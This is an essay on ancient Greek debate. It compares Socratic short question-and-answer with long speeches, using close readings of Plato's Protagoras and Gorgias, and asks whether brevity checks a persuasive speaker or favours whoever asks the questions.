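# Socratic short question-and-answer versus long speeches as a check on persuasive power

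## Short answers, long speeches and who asks the questions

Greeks of the late fifth and early fourth centuries BCE treated arguing by brief question-and-answer and arguing by long speech as separate skills. Most readers meet the contrast in the dialogues of Plato (about 427–347 BCE), where the philosopher Socrates asks famous speakers to give up speechmaking and answer short questions, agreeing or disagreeing at each step. Socrates presents this as a help to the listener, who easily loses track of a long speech, but several of the people he questions come to suspect that it mainly helps the questioner.

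The suspicion matters most when one party argues much better than the other. A rule of short answers might then protect the weaker party, or it might give the stronger one more chances to steer the conversation. Researchers still study this problem. Computer scientists have proved theorems about weak questioners facing powerful answerers, and more recently experimenters have had people talk with AI systems that argue well.

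### Persuasion in Athens

An Athenian who wanted to win a lawsuit or carry a vote had to speak to a crowd. Bers and Lanni (2003) describe the courts in *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System*. Each litigant spoke for himself, though he could give some of his time to a friend. He often delivered a text by a hired speech-writer while claiming to be no speaker. A water-clock, one pot draining into another, measured his time, and an attendant plugged it while laws and evidence were read. Some private cases took less than an hour, and no trial ran past a day. In the fourth century the smallest jury had 201 members, and some important cases went before 1,001, 1,501 or 2,001.

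A juror who doubted a claim could do little about it. The presiding magistrate, chosen by lot, neither stopped irrelevant material nor explained the law, and no formal mechanism kept a speaker from misrepresenting a statute. Jurors did heckle speakers, and Bers and Lanni think this may even have served justice, since men who knew the law or the witness could pass on what they knew. But when the speeches ended, the jurors voted by secret ballot without withdrawing to deliberate or giving reasons, and no higher court heard appeals. In the fifth century a litigant could cross-examine witnesses, but from early in the fourth a witness merely stepped forward and swore to a statement that the litigant had drafted.

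*Plato and Athenian Justice* (2013) points out that Athens set strict time limits for speakers only in its courts. So when Plato's Socrates asks in the *Theaetetus* whether to "fix the limits of truth by the clock", he has juries in mind. The Assembly, the regular meeting of male citizens, also decided by listening to speakers and voting. According to the online reference work Dēmos, its business ranged from war and treaties to the regulation of ferry boats.

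These audiences made skill in speaking worth paying for. In Plato's *Gorgias* (tr. Lamb, 1925), Gorgias of Leontini, a celebrated teacher of rhetoric from Sicily, defines his art as the ability to persuade judges in court, statesmen in the council and the people in the Assembly. He also agrees with Socrates that nobody could teach so large a crowd about such weighty matters in a short time, and that the crowd comes away with belief but not knowledge. Gorgias was one of the sophists, paid teachers whose subjects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, ranged from rhetoric to mathematics. Sophists made their names, and some of their money, by giving prepared speeches, called displays, before an audience. In Plato's *Hippias Major* (tr. Fowler, 1926), the sophist Hippias of Elis boasts that one visit to Sicily brought him more than 150 minas.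 A mina was a hundred drachmas and a craftsman earned roughly a drachma a day, so this was about forty years' pay, though Plato's portrait is comic and Hippias may never have made the boast.

### The terms and the rules

A *long speech* (Greek *makrologia*) is continuous speaking that listeners cannot interrupt with questions. In Plato's *Protagoras* (tr. Lamb, 1924), Socrates compares public speakers to books, which can neither answer nor ask questions. Pettersson (2017), in *Dangerous Voices*, reads the remark as a worry that speeches, like books, deceive because they leave no room for question and answer.

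In a *short-answer exchange* (*brachylogia*, brief speech), a *questioner* asks brief questions one at a time and an *answerer* answers each briefly. The questioner chooses the steps of the argument, and the answerer grants or refuses each one. Agreement to a single step is an *assent*.

The questioner usually wants a *refutation* (*elenchos*), in which he derives the contradictory of the answerer's claim from things the answerer has granted. A short example survives outside Plato, in the anonymous *Dissoi Logoi*, or "contrasting arguments" (tr. Robinson, 1979). *On the Unity of the Dissoi Logoi* (Wolfsdorf, 2020) reports that scholars generally date the work to the first decade or so after the Peloponnesian War, which ended in 404 BCE. In the example, someone maintains that good and bad are the same. The questioner asks whether he has ever done his parents any good, and he says he has done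 them a great deal. The questioner concludes that he then ought to do them a great deal of bad, if the two are the same.

The refutation needs only one admission, which few sons would refuse to make. But the people under attack held a more careful view, that the same thing is good for one person and bad for another, as illness is bad for the sick and good for doctors. The question leaves out whom the thing is good or bad for, and an answerer who replies with a plain yes leaves it out too. Elsewhere in the same work, the author does ask for this kind of qualification. Faced with the claim that a man both exists and does not exist, he asks whether this means in some particular respect or in every respect.

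In the basic form of a refutation, the answerer asserts *p* and grants *q₁* to *qₙ*, and the questioner shows that the *q*s together imply not-*p*. This proves that *p* and the *q*s cannot all be true, but not that *p* is the false one, and at one such point Socrates asks Protagoras which of two propositions they should reject. Scholars still disagree about what a refutation can establish when its premises have no authority beyond the answerer's agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Hugh Benson's view that a refutation may show only that the answerer is confused with Gregory Vlastos's argument that Socrates has grounds for keeping beliefs that have survived many such tests.

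Argument by question and answer is *dialectic* when it aims at truth or understanding, and *eristic* when it aims only at winning. In the *Protagoras*, the sophist Prodicus draws a similar distinction when he begs the two disputants to dispute as friends do and not to wrangle like enemies. The Greek verb for wrangling, *erizein*, shares its root with "eristic". Because dialectic and eristic can use the same moves, a transcript might not show which was going on.

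Socrates requires an answerer to answer briefly, to say only what he believes (the *sincerity rule*), and to reach agreement with him on each step before they move to the next. When Protagoras offers to let a premise stand for the sake of argument, Plato has Socrates protest that he wants no "if you like", because he means to test the two of them as well as the statement. Socrates tells Gorgias that he will ask even about what seems obvious, so that neither of them gets into the habit of guessing at the other's meaning. Under these rules the answerer alone judges the outcome, whatever an audience may think.

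### Judges and advocates at once

Plato states the case for doing without an audience's verdict in Book 1 of the *Republic* (tr. Shorey, 1930). Thrasymachus, another teacher of rhetoric, has argued at length that the unjust life is better than the just one. Glaucon, a young companion of Socrates, is not convinced, and Socrates offers him two ways of replying (348a–b). They could answer Thrasymachus with a speech listing the advantages of justice, let him reply, and then reply again. But then somebody would have to count and measure the goods on each side, and they would need judges to decide. If they instead proceed by agreeing on what they accept, they will themselves be "both judges and pleaders". Glaucon prefers the second way.

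An exchange of long speeches is like a small Athenian trial. Each speaker lists advantages, and neither has any reason to accept how the other weighs them, so a third party has to do the weighing. If the two instead proceed by agreeing on each step, they don't need a third party, but most of the judging passes to the answerer, who is himself a party to the dispute and has to rule on each step before he can see where it leads.

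Thrasymachus does not answer carefully. He has said that the unjust man is intelligent and good. Socrates gets him to agree that the just man tries to outdo only the unjust, while the unjust man tries to outdo everybody, and that each man is of the same sort as whatever he resembles. Socrates then turns to music and medicine, where the expert wants to outdo only the ignorant, while the ignorant man wants to outdo everyone. They agree that the expert is wise and that the wise man is good. So the just man resembles the wise and good, the unjust man resembles the bad and ignorant, and by the earlier agreement each is what he resembles. Paul Shorey, the translator, thinks the conclusion sound but calls the argument a verbal fallacy. Likeness in one respect supports a conclusion about that respect only. Thrasymachus had accepted the principle that each man is what he resembles with a careless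 "What else do you suppose?" some time before Socrates used it.

Thrasymachus sweats, blushes and stops cooperating. He says he has an answer, but Socrates would call it a harangue, so unless he may speak at length he will nod along as people do to old women telling stories. Socrates objects that he must not answer against his own belief. Thrasymachus says he will do it to please him, and Socrates goes on asking. The sincerity rule had already weakened. Earlier, Thrasymachus had asked what difference it made whether he believed what he was saying, and Socrates had replied that it made none. By the end of the conversation Socrates is still getting assents, but Thrasymachus, one of the two judges of the argument, has stopped judging it.

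### Brevity as a sophist's skill

The sophists claimed to be skilled at short answers as well as long speeches. When Socrates asks Gorgias for brief answers, Gorgias warns that some questions need long ones, then claims that nobody can say the same thing in fewer words than he can. Socrates says that Protagoras could speak on the same subject either at length, without running out of things to say, or so briefly that no one could be briefer, and that he could teach others to do both. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (tr. Fowler, 1914), Socrates credits Gorgias and an earlier rhetorician, Tisias, with inventing both conciseness and "measureless length on all subjects". He adds that Prodicus laughed when he heard of this and said that he alone had found the right art, which was to speak at reasonable length.

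Plato was hostile to the sophists, but the *Dissoi Logoi* supports his account here. Its eighth chapter holds that the same man, by the same art, can converse in brief questions and answers, plead a case and speak in public. It adds that a man who can converse this way must be able to answer on every subject, and so must know every subject. Hippias makes a similar offer in Plato's *Hippias Minor* (tr. Fowler, 1926), where he says that he goes to the festival at Olympia ready to speak on any of his prepared subjects and to answer whatever anyone asks.

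So brevity alone did not hinder a practised persuader. Gorgias remarks that nobody has asked him anything new for many years, which suggests that in such sessions a stranger asked one question, got a polished reply, and gave way to the next. Socrates, by contrast, keeps questioning the same person and builds each question on the previous answers. This makes evasion harder, and also lets him lead the answerer a long way from where they started.

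### When the stronger arguer answers, and when he asks

The *Hippias Minor* shows both effects within a few pages. Hippias has just given a speech on Homer. Socrates could not follow it, but he did not want to ask questions in front of a crowd or interrupt the performance, so he asks once most people have left. Hippias had called Odysseus the "wiliest" of the Greeks at Troy, and when Socrates asks about the word, he learns that Hippias means "false". Up to this point the puzzled listener is questioning the celebrated expert, and short answers work as Socrates says they do, by letting him stop the expert at a word he did not follow.

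The advantage then shifts to Socrates. Hippias agrees that a man who lacks the power to speak falsely would not be a false man. He also agrees that an expert in arithmetic has the greatest power to speak falsely about it, since an ignorant man who tries to lie may say something true by accident. Socrates concludes that the false man and the true man are the same person, the expert, although Hippias had called them complete opposites. This conclusion requires that the power to speak falsely be sufficient for being a liar. Hippias had at first said only that false men have the power to deceive, which makes it necessary. But shortly before the arithmetic example, Socrates had asked, as if summing up, whether the false are those who are "wise and powerful in uttering falsehoods". Hippias said yes, and so equated the liar with anyone able to lie.

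Hippias sees that something has gone wrong, though he cannot say what. He complains that Socrates always picks out the hardest part of an argument and never addresses the whole subject. He proposes that they each give a speech and let the bystanders decide who speaks better. Socrates later tells him that he could not follow a long speech. This plea was reasonable earlier, when it came from a confused listener, but now it prevents Hippias, who is himself confused, from answering in the only form he thinks he could. Even Socrates does not hold firmly to the argument's conclusion, and says that he goes back and forth.

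Whether short answers check a persuasive speaker therefore depends on who asks the questions. If the stronger arguer answers, short answers keep him from burying a point, and the weaker party chooses what to press, provided he can think of the right question. If the stronger arguer asks, he picks the order and wording of every step, and short answers keep the other from adding a qualification his position needs. The answerer can still refuse a step, but only if he notices it. He is also responsible for the result. When an imagined critic objects to a claim in the *Protagoras*, Socrates points out that Protagoras made it and that he himself only asked the questions.

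Either speaker can ask or answer. Socrates lets Polus, a younger rhetorician who takes over from Gorgias, choose between the two roles, and Plato has him choose to ask. Protagoras also takes a turn as questioner. The stronger arguer does not always appear stronger, since Socrates regularly describes himself as the slow one.

Plato wrote both sides of these conversations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the Socrates of the shorter dialogues as Plato's character, though some scholars think he is a reasonable likeness of the historical man. Nobody recorded what Hippias or Thrasymachus said. Hippias misses the difference between a necessary and a sufficient condition because Plato wrote him that way, and a real sophist with a living to protect might have noticed it at once or walked out sooner. Since readers can go back and check each step, the dialogues can show how a rule of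 short answers might work and exactly where it might fail, but they are not evidence of how often either happens.

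## The Protagoras: a quarrel over the length of answers

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates almost walks out because he and Protagoras cannot agree on how long an answer may be. He has come on behalf of Hippocrates, a young Athenian who is eager to study with Protagoras but has never heard him speak. Socrates warned Hippocrates that teachings are riskier to buy than food. A buyer can take food home and ask an expert about it before he eats, but he takes a teaching straight into his soul and leaves already harmed or helped. They find Protagoras at the house of Callias, a rich Athenian, with the sophists Hippias and Prodicus.

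### A long speech and a small question

Protagoras promises to make Hippocrates better every day at running his household and at speaking and acting in public affairs. Socrates doubts that anyone can teach this. He says the Athenians take advice on shipbuilding only from shipwrights but listen to anybody on policy, so they must think that nobody can teach political skill. He adds that Pericles, the city's leading statesman, failed to pass on his own excellence to his sons.

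Protagoras replies with a fable and then an argument, which together fill about eight pages in the standard edition (320c–328d). In the fable, Zeus gives justice and respect to every human being, because cities could not exist if only a few had them. Protagoras then argues that people who punish in order to deter must believe that virtue can be learned. He says that parents, schools and laws all teach it, so nobody can point to its special teachers, just as nobody can name the teachers of Greek. Good men have bad sons, he says, because talent varies, as it would in a city where everyone played the flute. He claims to be better than others at helping people towards virtue, and worth his fee.

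Socrates says he sat spellbound by this speech for some time, waiting for more. Pettersson, drawing on earlier scholars, thinks its length hides a tension. Protagoras must tell a democratic audience that everyone has a share of virtue, but also tell customers that they need an expert. The comparison with Greek partly reconciles the two claims, since everyone speaks the language and some speak it better. But a listener might want to ask about it, and he can't while the speech lasts.

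Socrates says he is convinced except on one small point, then likens public speakers to books and to bronze vessels, which ring on after a blow until somebody puts a hand on them. Speakers who are asked a small question similarly stretch their reply into a long speech (328e–329b). The two comparisons describe different faults, since a book gives no answer and an orator answers at such length that the question gets lost. Protagoras's listeners also couldn't go back over what he had said, as a reader can with a book.

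Short answers would help with both faults if the questioner asked about the right things. Socrates asks whether justice, temperance and holiness are parts of virtue or different names for one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this question does not directly address Protagoras' claims. Nobody returns to his argument about punishment or his explanation of disappointing sons.

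Protagoras says that the virtues differ as the parts of a face do. Socrates then asks whether holiness can be "not just, and therefore unjust". The inference is bad, since a stone is neither just nor unjust. Protagoras replies that the matter is less simple and needs a distinction, but he never draws one. Instead he offers to let the point stand, and Socrates refuses. A second argument gets him to admit, very reluctantly, that wisdom and temperance seem to be the same.

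Socrates next asks whether a man can be temperate in acting unjustly. Protagoras says he would be ashamed to agree, though many people do, and Socrates lets him answer on their behalf. The questions soon turn to what is good, and Protagoras, by now irritated, says that some things are good without being profitable to human beings. When Socrates presses him to explain, he gives an answer that the company cheers (334a–c). He lists things that benefit horses, cattle, dogs or trees. Dung, he says, is good for a plant's roots but ruinous to its shoots. Oil is bad for plants and for the hair of other animals but good for human hair and skin, and doctors let the sick have only a trace of it in their food.

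The answer is more relevant than it looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Socrates seems about to say that justice and temperance both aim at what benefits human beings, and Protagoras points out that "beneficial" is incomplete until one says for whom. The answerer in the *Dissoi Logoi* needed this qualification and failed to make it. Still, Protagoras could have made the point in one sentence.

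### Who decides how long an answer should be

Socrates now pleads a bad memory and asks Protagoras to shorten his answers, just as he would speak louder to someone hard of hearing. Protagoras asks whether he should make them shorter than they ought to be, and Socrates says no. Protagoras then asks who should judge the right length, himself or Socrates. Without answering, Socrates brings up Protagoras' reputation for brevity and asks him to be brief now. Protagoras replies that he has fought many contests of words, and that if he had argued the way each opponent demanded, he would have beaten nobody and made no name among the Greeks (335a).

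Socrates says he has an appointment and gets up to leave, but Callias catches him by the arm and the cloak. Socrates replies that Callias might as well ask him to keep pace with Criso, a champion runner. Anyone who wants to see the two run together must ask Criso to slow down, because Socrates cannot run as fast.

The bystanders in Plato's scene then try to save the conversation. Callias thinks it fair that each man should talk in his own way. Alcibiades, a young aristocrat who takes Socrates' side, objects that the two are not in the same position, because Socrates has admitted that he cannot match Protagoras at long speeches. Alcibiades says that if Protagoras will admit he is the weaker at argument, the matter is closed. Otherwise, Protagoras should argue by question and answer and stop drawing out his replies until most of his hearers forget the point. Critias wants the company to take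 neither side and beg both men to go on. Prodicus asks the audience to listen to both speakers but give more weight to the wiser, which assumes they can already tell who is wiser.

Hippias proposes a compromise. Socrates should not insist on extreme brevity, Protagoras should not sail out of sight of land on a sea of words, and an umpire should watch the length of what each man says. The company applauds. Socrates objects that an inferior should not oversee his betters, that an equal would only do what they would do themselves, and that nobody is wiser than Protagoras. Hippias had asked for a judge of length, though, and the objection would be fair only against a judge of the argument. In the Athenian courts, an attendant timed speeches with a water-clock and did not have to be wiser than the litigants. Perhaps Hippias' umpire would have needed more judgement than the attendant, since the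 length of an answer doesn't show whether it is to the point.

Socrates suggests instead that Protagoras ask questions while he answers, and that they then switch roles, with the whole company supervising. In the *Republic* he praises short answers for needing no outside judge, but here he wants an audience to enforce them. Everyone agrees, though Protagoras does so very unwillingly. He gets to ask questions first, but must then go back to giving short answers.

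### Socrates' speech about a poem

Protagoras turns out to be good at asking questions. He quotes an ode by Simonides, a poet from the island of Ceos, and gets Socrates to say that he knows the poem well, that it is finely composed, and that no poem is finely composed if the poet contradicts himself. The audience roars when Protagoras then points out that Simonides says it is hard for a man to become truly good, and a little later blames the sage Pittacus for saying that it is hard to be good.

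Socrates later tells a friend that he felt as if a skilful boxer had hit him, and that he appealed to Prodicus only to gain time. So even Socrates, who usually asks the questions, cannot answer quickly enough when he is questioned. He then argues, with support from Prodicus, an expert in fine verbal distinctions, that becoming good is hard but being good is something else. Protagoras thinks this solution is worse than the original problem, since everyone agrees that keeping virtue is the hardest thing in the world. Socrates then gets Prodicus to say that by "hard" Simonides meant "bad". When Protagoras rejects this too, Socrates agrees with him and says that Prodicus must have been joking.

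Socrates had promised to show how an answerer ought to answer, but he then spends about five pages (342a–347a) explaining the entire poem. He begins by praising brevity. He says that the Spartans are secretly the best philosophers in Greece, and that the humblest of them will seem dull in conversation until he offers one short remark that makes the other man look like a child. Socrates then finds in the poem his own doctrine that nobody does wrong willingly. Simonides had written that he praises everyone who willingly does nothing base. Socrates attaches "willingly" to the praising, so that the poet willingly praises everyone who does nothing base. Pettersson reports a basic consensus among scholars that Socrates is misreading the poem, and several of those Pettersson cites think the misreading is deliberate.

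Nobody objects to Socrates' long speech. Prodicus and Hippias had urged him to give it, although they were now among the supervisors of the discussion. When it ends, Hippias compliments him and offers to give a speech of his own. Pettersson counts eight longer speeches by Socrates inside the dialogue and five by everyone else combined. Socrates makes long speeches in the *Gorgias* too.

Socrates now asks to leave poetry alone (347c–348a). He compares people who discuss poems to uneducated drinkers who hire flute-girls because they cannot entertain one another with their own talk. They cannot ask the poet what he meant, so they disagree and have no way to settle it. Educated people, he says, should use their own voices and test each other. This repeats his complaint about books, and it also counts against the interpretation he has just given, which he does not withdraw.

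The settlement allows Protagoras to go on asking questions. Socrates lets him choose whether to ask or answer, but Protagoras will not say which he will do. Alcibiades asks Callias aloud whether this is decent behaviour. Protagoras is ashamed, Callias and nearly everyone else beg him to continue, and he agrees to answer.

### The courageous and the confident

Socrates first gives him a chance to change his position, which is a real protection for an answerer, and Protagoras takes it. He now says that four of the virtues are fairly alike but that courage is quite different, since many people are unjust, unholy, dissolute and ignorant and yet outstandingly courageous. Socrates questions him about this (349e–351b), and Protagoras grants the following:

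1. Courageous people are confident. (Lamb translates "bold".)
2. People who know what they are doing, such as divers who go down wells and trained horsemen, are more confident than people who don't, and each is more confident after learning than before.
3. Some people who know nothing of these things are very confident too, but they are out of their minds, and to call them courageous would make courage something base.

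Socrates infers that the wisest are the most confident and therefore the most courageous, so wisdom is courage. Protagoras objects that Socrates has misremembered his answer. He says he agreed that the courageous are confident, but nobody asked him whether the confident are courageous, and he would have said "Not all" if anyone had.

Protagoras is right, because to get from "most confident" to "most courageous", Socrates needs all confident people to be courageous, and Protagoras had granted only that all courageous people are confident. Treating a statement as if it also held the other way round is the *converse error*, like concluding that every bird is a sparrow because every sparrow is a bird. Protagoras illustrates the error with a parallel case. Strong people are powerful, and people who have learned to wrestle are more powerful than people who haven't, so by Socrates' method wisdom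 would be strength. But strength comes from a person's constitution and upbringing, while power can also come from knowledge, madness or rage. Confidence differs from courage in the same way.

This is Protagoras's best moment as an answerer. It shows that an answerer must remember the exact wording of what he granted, notice when it comes back in a different form, and be willing to stop the argument and say so. Even Protagoras objected only when he heard the conclusion. Just before the inference, Socrates had asked what he meant by the courageous, "Surely the same as bold men?", and he had said yes. In Lamb's English, he thereby granted the converse that he then says nobody put to him. He can hardly have meant to, since he had just said that the mad are confident without being courageous, but he let the question pass.

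Protagoras' protest runs to about 300 words in English, longer than the answer about oil and dung that had made Socrates complain about his own poor memory, but this time Socrates does not complain. Protagoras could have said "Not all confident people are courageous" in a short answer, but he needed more room for the wrestling example, which makes the fault in Socrates' argument plain.

Even after his protest, Protagoras is open to an objection. He has granted that the courageous are confident. If his remark about the mad covers everyone who is confident without knowledge, he has also granted that no such person is courageous. It follows that every courageous person has knowledge. This contradicts his claim that many ignorant people are outstandingly courageous, though it does not show that courage and wisdom are the same thing. He could reply that he meant only some of the confident, or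 that knowing how to dive down a well is not the knowledge he had in mind. Socrates never puts the argument to him but changes the subject without comment, which Pettersson considers significant.

Socrates tries again with an argument about pleasure. He asks whether pleasant things are good in so far as they are pleasant. Protagoras says it is safer, both for this answer and for the rest of his life, to reply that some are not. Socrates then invites him to help instruct an imaginary crowd of ordinary people, and for several pages Protagoras reports what they would have to say. They can name no good except pleasure. When Socrates asks the sophists for their own view, they all accept that the pleasant is good.

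Soon afterwards Socrates argues that going to war is honourable and therefore good, and asks whether it is therefore also pleasant. Protagoras says that they have certainly admitted this. But he and the others had explicitly agreed only that the pleasant is good, and this step requires the good to be pleasant. The crowd's answers did lend it some support. Protagoras had caught the converse error about courage, but he does not ask which of the two claims he granted here. Socrates goes on to conclude that courage is wisdom about what is and is not dreadful. Protagoras nods reluctantly, then stops answering. Pressed once more, he says that to oblige Socrates he will call it impossible, by what they have admitted, for the most ignorant to be the most courageous.

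### Socrates' reasons for brevity

Socrates' claim that he has a bad memory is not believable. The answer he complained about takes fewer than 250 words in English, and as soon as he leaves the house he repeats the whole conversation to a friend, including all eight pages of Protagoras' speech. He also evidently did not have the appointment he had claimed. Pettersson calls the plea of bad memory a trick. Alcibiades has a better version of it, that most of the *hearers* forget the point when an answer is long. But people also have to remember a lot in a short-answer exchange. The courage argument depended on the order of two words in something Protagoras had granted several questions earlier. An answerer who misremembers what he granted may not notice, whereas a listener who loses track of a speech usually does.

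The stronger reason for brevity is that it lets a listener stop the speaker and ask questions. Cicero explains this in *De Finibus* (2.1–3), a work on ethics from 45 BCE. Torquatus, a follower of Epicurus, has just argued in one continuous speech that pleasure is the highest good. Cicero enjoyed the speech, but he would rather stop at each point and settle what each side grants and denies. He compares an unbroken speech to a torrent that sweeps along all kinds of things, so the listener can't catch hold of any of them or slow it down.

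Cicero adds that halting makes it easier to draw "the conclusion you desire" from what the other side has admitted. This describes a questioner who already knows what he wants to conclude. Pausing lets a listener inspect each claim, but it also lets such a questioner collect the premises he needs. Torquatus soon complains of quibbling and asks for continuous speeches again, and Cicero gives way.

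Socrates' remaining reason is that short answers test the person as well as the statement, but they test the person only if he follows the sincerity rule. Yet Socrates lets Protagoras answer for other people, first about injustice and later about pleasure, and Protagoras says he is making the final concession to oblige Socrates. A speech is no better a test of belief. Cicero complains that in the philosophical schools of his day a pupil would state an opinion and then sit silent while the teacher argued against it, so nobody could tell whether the pupil believed it.

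### Protagoras' objection

Protagoras has a point, even if he sounds vain, when he says that he would never have won on his opponents' terms. Alcibiades, who is on Socrates' side, says that he would be surprised if Socrates gave way to anyone in argument, so when Socrates asks for short answers, he is asking Protagoras to argue in the way Socrates does best. The comparison with Criso obscures this, because a champion runner loses nothing by slowing down for a companion but gives up his lead by slowing down in a race. Socrates talks as if they were running together, but Protagoras, with pupils and two rival sophists watching, thinks that he is in a race. Pettersson agrees with Protagoras about the discussion of courage, and thinks that Socrates is trying there to make him contradict himself rather than to help him follow.

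Short answers favoured Socrates, but a rule can favour one side and still be good, and long speeches favoured Protagoras at least as much. He defended them only by saying that they had won him contests, which gives a listener no reason to want them. He had a better point when he asked who should decide the proper length, and nobody answered him. In practice Socrates decided, by threatening to leave a gathering that badly wanted him to stay, and he then spoke for as long as he liked about Simonides. A fairer rule might have kept the short questions but let the answerer explain himself at any length when he thought a question had left something out. Protagoras did this once, when they were discussing courage, and it served him well.

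Hippocrates, who was thinking of paying for lessons, says nothing after they enter the house. Whatever protection he got came through Socrates, who chose the questions. At the end Socrates observes that he and Protagoras seem to have exchanged positions. Socrates had denied that anyone can teach virtue but has been arguing that it is knowledge, while Protagoras, who teaches it for a fee, has been denying that it is knowledge. Pettersson concludes from this reversal that short questions can mislead as badly as long speeches, because their brevity makes every step look easy to inspect. Socrates wants to start again by asking what virtue is. Protagoras compliments him and says that they can do so another time. Plato does not say whether Hippocrates became Protagoras's student.

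## The Gorgias: two teachers of persuasion made to answer briefly

Protagoras insisted on the right to answer at length. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Gorgias, the most famous rhetorician in Greece, gives up that right within a few lines and soon contradicts himself about the art he teaches. Socrates then gives Gorgias's pupil Polus more favorable terms, but Polus does no better.

### Gorgias agrees to be brief

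Socrates arrives just after Gorgias has given a display and invited the company to ask him anything. Chaerephon, a friend of Socrates, asks what art Gorgias practises. Polus answers for his tired teacher that people have discovered many arts by experience, that the best men practise the best of them, and that Gorgias practises the finest of all. Socrates objects that the question was what the art is, not how good it is. Even a speech as short as Polus's, only a few lines, can dodge a question. When Socrates asks Gorgias himself, Gorgias answers in one word, "Rhetoric".

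Socrates proposes that they continue by question and answer, leave long speeches for another day, and keep each reply short (449b–c). Gorgias agrees to be as brief as he can. Socrates asks him to demonstrate this skill, and Gorgias answers the next two questions with a plain yes and accepts a compliment on his brevity.

At first the rule of brief answers works as a prospective pupil might hope. Socrates asks what the speeches of rhetoric are about, and Gorgias says "The greatest of human affairs, Socrates, and the best." In a display speech, that answer might have gone unchallenged. Here, Socrates imagines a doctor, a trainer and a businessman each protesting that his own product is the greatest good, and Gorgias has to say what he actually sells, the power to persuade crowds. Socrates later says that some people in the house may want to become pupils but would be ashamed to press Gorgias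 with questions, so he is asking on their behalf too (455c–d).

### How Gorgias contradicts himself

Gorgias does not always keep to short answers. Socrates points out that cities consult builders about walls and generals about war, and asks what orators can advise on. Gorgias replies with a speech of about a page and a half (456a–457c), and Socrates lets him finish. Steps 2 and 3 below come from that speech.

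1. Rhetoric persuades crowds about what is just and unjust, and gives them belief without knowledge (454b–455a).
2. If an orator and a doctor competed before a crowd for the post of physician, the orator would win (456b–c). Gorgias says he has often talked patients into surgery when the doctors could not.
3. If a pupil misuses rhetoric, people should blame the pupil and not the teacher, just as they should not blame a boxing teacher whose pupil hits his own father (456c–457c).
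4. A pupil who does not already know what is just will learn it from Gorgias (460a).
5. A man who has learnt building is a builder, and a man who has learnt music is a musician, so a man who has learnt what is just is just (460b).
6. A just man never wishes to act unjustly, so the orator never wishes to do wrong (460b–c).

The last step contradicts the third, because if no trained orator wishes to do wrong, there are no guilty pupils to blame (460d–461b).

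The first two steps set up the question that produces step 4, though they are not part of the contradiction. Socrates gets Gorgias to agree that a "crowd" here means ignorant people, to whom the orator seems to know more than the doctor. He then asks whether the same is true of justice. Must pupils know what is just, or does Gorgias teach them only to seem good when they are not? When the question is put that way, Gorgias can hardly say that he teaches speaking and leaves justice to others, especially in front of potential customers. He replies that he supposes a pupil who doesn't know these things will learn them from him too.

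Step 5 is the weakest. A man can learn to build without wanting to build, and he may know exactly what he owes and not pay it. Socrates argues elsewhere that virtue is knowledge, which would make the step true, but Gorgias has never said that he believes this and Socrates doesn't argue for it here. He only lists justice after several crafts, and Gorgias answers, "Absolutely, I presume." By the reasoning Socrates used about arithmetic in the *Hippias Minor*, a pupil who had learnt justice would be the man best able to act unjustly.

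Before starting the refutation, Socrates warned Gorgias that his statements did not seem to agree, said that he himself would be as glad to be refuted as to refute, and offered to drop the matter (457c–458b). Gorgias said he felt the same but that the audience might be tired. The audience applauded for more, and Gorgias decided it would be shameful to refuse after challenging everyone to question him.

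The historical Gorgias might have been harder to refute than Plato's character. Enos (1991), in *Socrates Questions Gorgias*, argues from the surviving fragments of Gorgias' work that he would not have granted Socrates' assumption that terms such as "rhetoric" and "justice" have a real meaning regardless of what people agree on, and would have turned the conversation to that question instead. Enos also finds it hard to imagine Gorgias accepting the demand for short answers.

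### The terms offered to Polus

Polus breaks in to say that Gorgias was ashamed, as anybody would be, to deny that he knows what is just and can teach it, and that leading a discussion that way is very bad taste (461b–c). Socrates offers to take back anything that Polus thinks he and Gorgias wrongly admitted, provided that Polus gives up long speeches. Polus asks whether he isn't allowed to say as much as he likes. Socrates replies that losing that freedom in Athens, of all places, would be hard on Polus, but that it would be just as hard on Socrates if he could not leave while Polus talked on and refused to answer. He proposes that they take turns asking and answering (461d–462a).

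The right to retract is a serious protection because, once the answerer knows the conclusion, he can reconsider what he agreed to earlier.

Polus could have rescued Gorgias by withdrawing the claim to teach justice, which he has just identified as the damaging admission. Instead he chooses to ask questions, but does it badly. When Socrates calls rhetoric a knack of producing pleasure, Polus at once asks whether that makes it a fine thing, though he hasn't yet found out what kind of knack it is. Soon Socrates is choosing the questions as well as answering them. He tells Polus to ask what art cookery is, and when Polus does, Socrates answers that it is not an art at all (462d).

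Socrates then gives a speech, also about a page and a half long, to explain that rhetoric flatters the soul as cookery flatters the body (464b–465d). He admits that this is odd after forbidding Polus to make speeches. His excuse is that Polus did not understand his short answers, and he says that Polus may also speak at length if Socrates fails to understand him. Irani, in *The Purpose of Rhetorical Form in Plato*, takes the excuse seriously. On this reading, Socrates allows long speeches that help a listener understand and objects only to those that aim just to convince. Irani supports this by noting that Socrates never complains about the length of a much longer speech by Callicles, the Athenian with whom Gorgias is staying. This reading makes Socrates more consistent but his rule much looser, since a speaker can always say that his speech is meant to help people understand.

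### One witness instead of many

Polus argues that a wrongdoer can be happy. His example is Archelaus, who took the throne of Macedonia after murdering his uncle and his cousin. Archelaus then drowned his half-brother, a boy of about seven, in a well, and told the boy's mother that her son had fallen in while chasing a goose. Polus asks sarcastically whether this man is the most wretched in Macedonia.

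Socrates says that people in court try to refute an opponent who has one witness or none by calling many respectable witnesses of their own (471e–472c). Sometimes a man loses because many reputable people testify falsely against him. Socrates concedes that nearly everyone in Athens would testify for Polus, including the whole house of Pericles. But Socrates, though only one man, still disagrees, and he holds that Polus has proved nothing without his agreement. By the same standard, Socrates will have achieved nothing unless he can produce Polus himself as his one witness.

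Polus describes a failed usurper whose captors rack, blind and burn him, and asks whether such a man is happier than one who gets away with it. He laughs at Socrates' answer, then tells him to ask anyone in the room. Socrates replies that he is no politician, and that people laughed at him the last time he had to put a question to the vote. In a note in *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1925), the translator Lamb explains that Socrates is joking about an event in 406 BCE, when he refused to put to the vote an illegal proposal against the generals who had fought at Arginusae.

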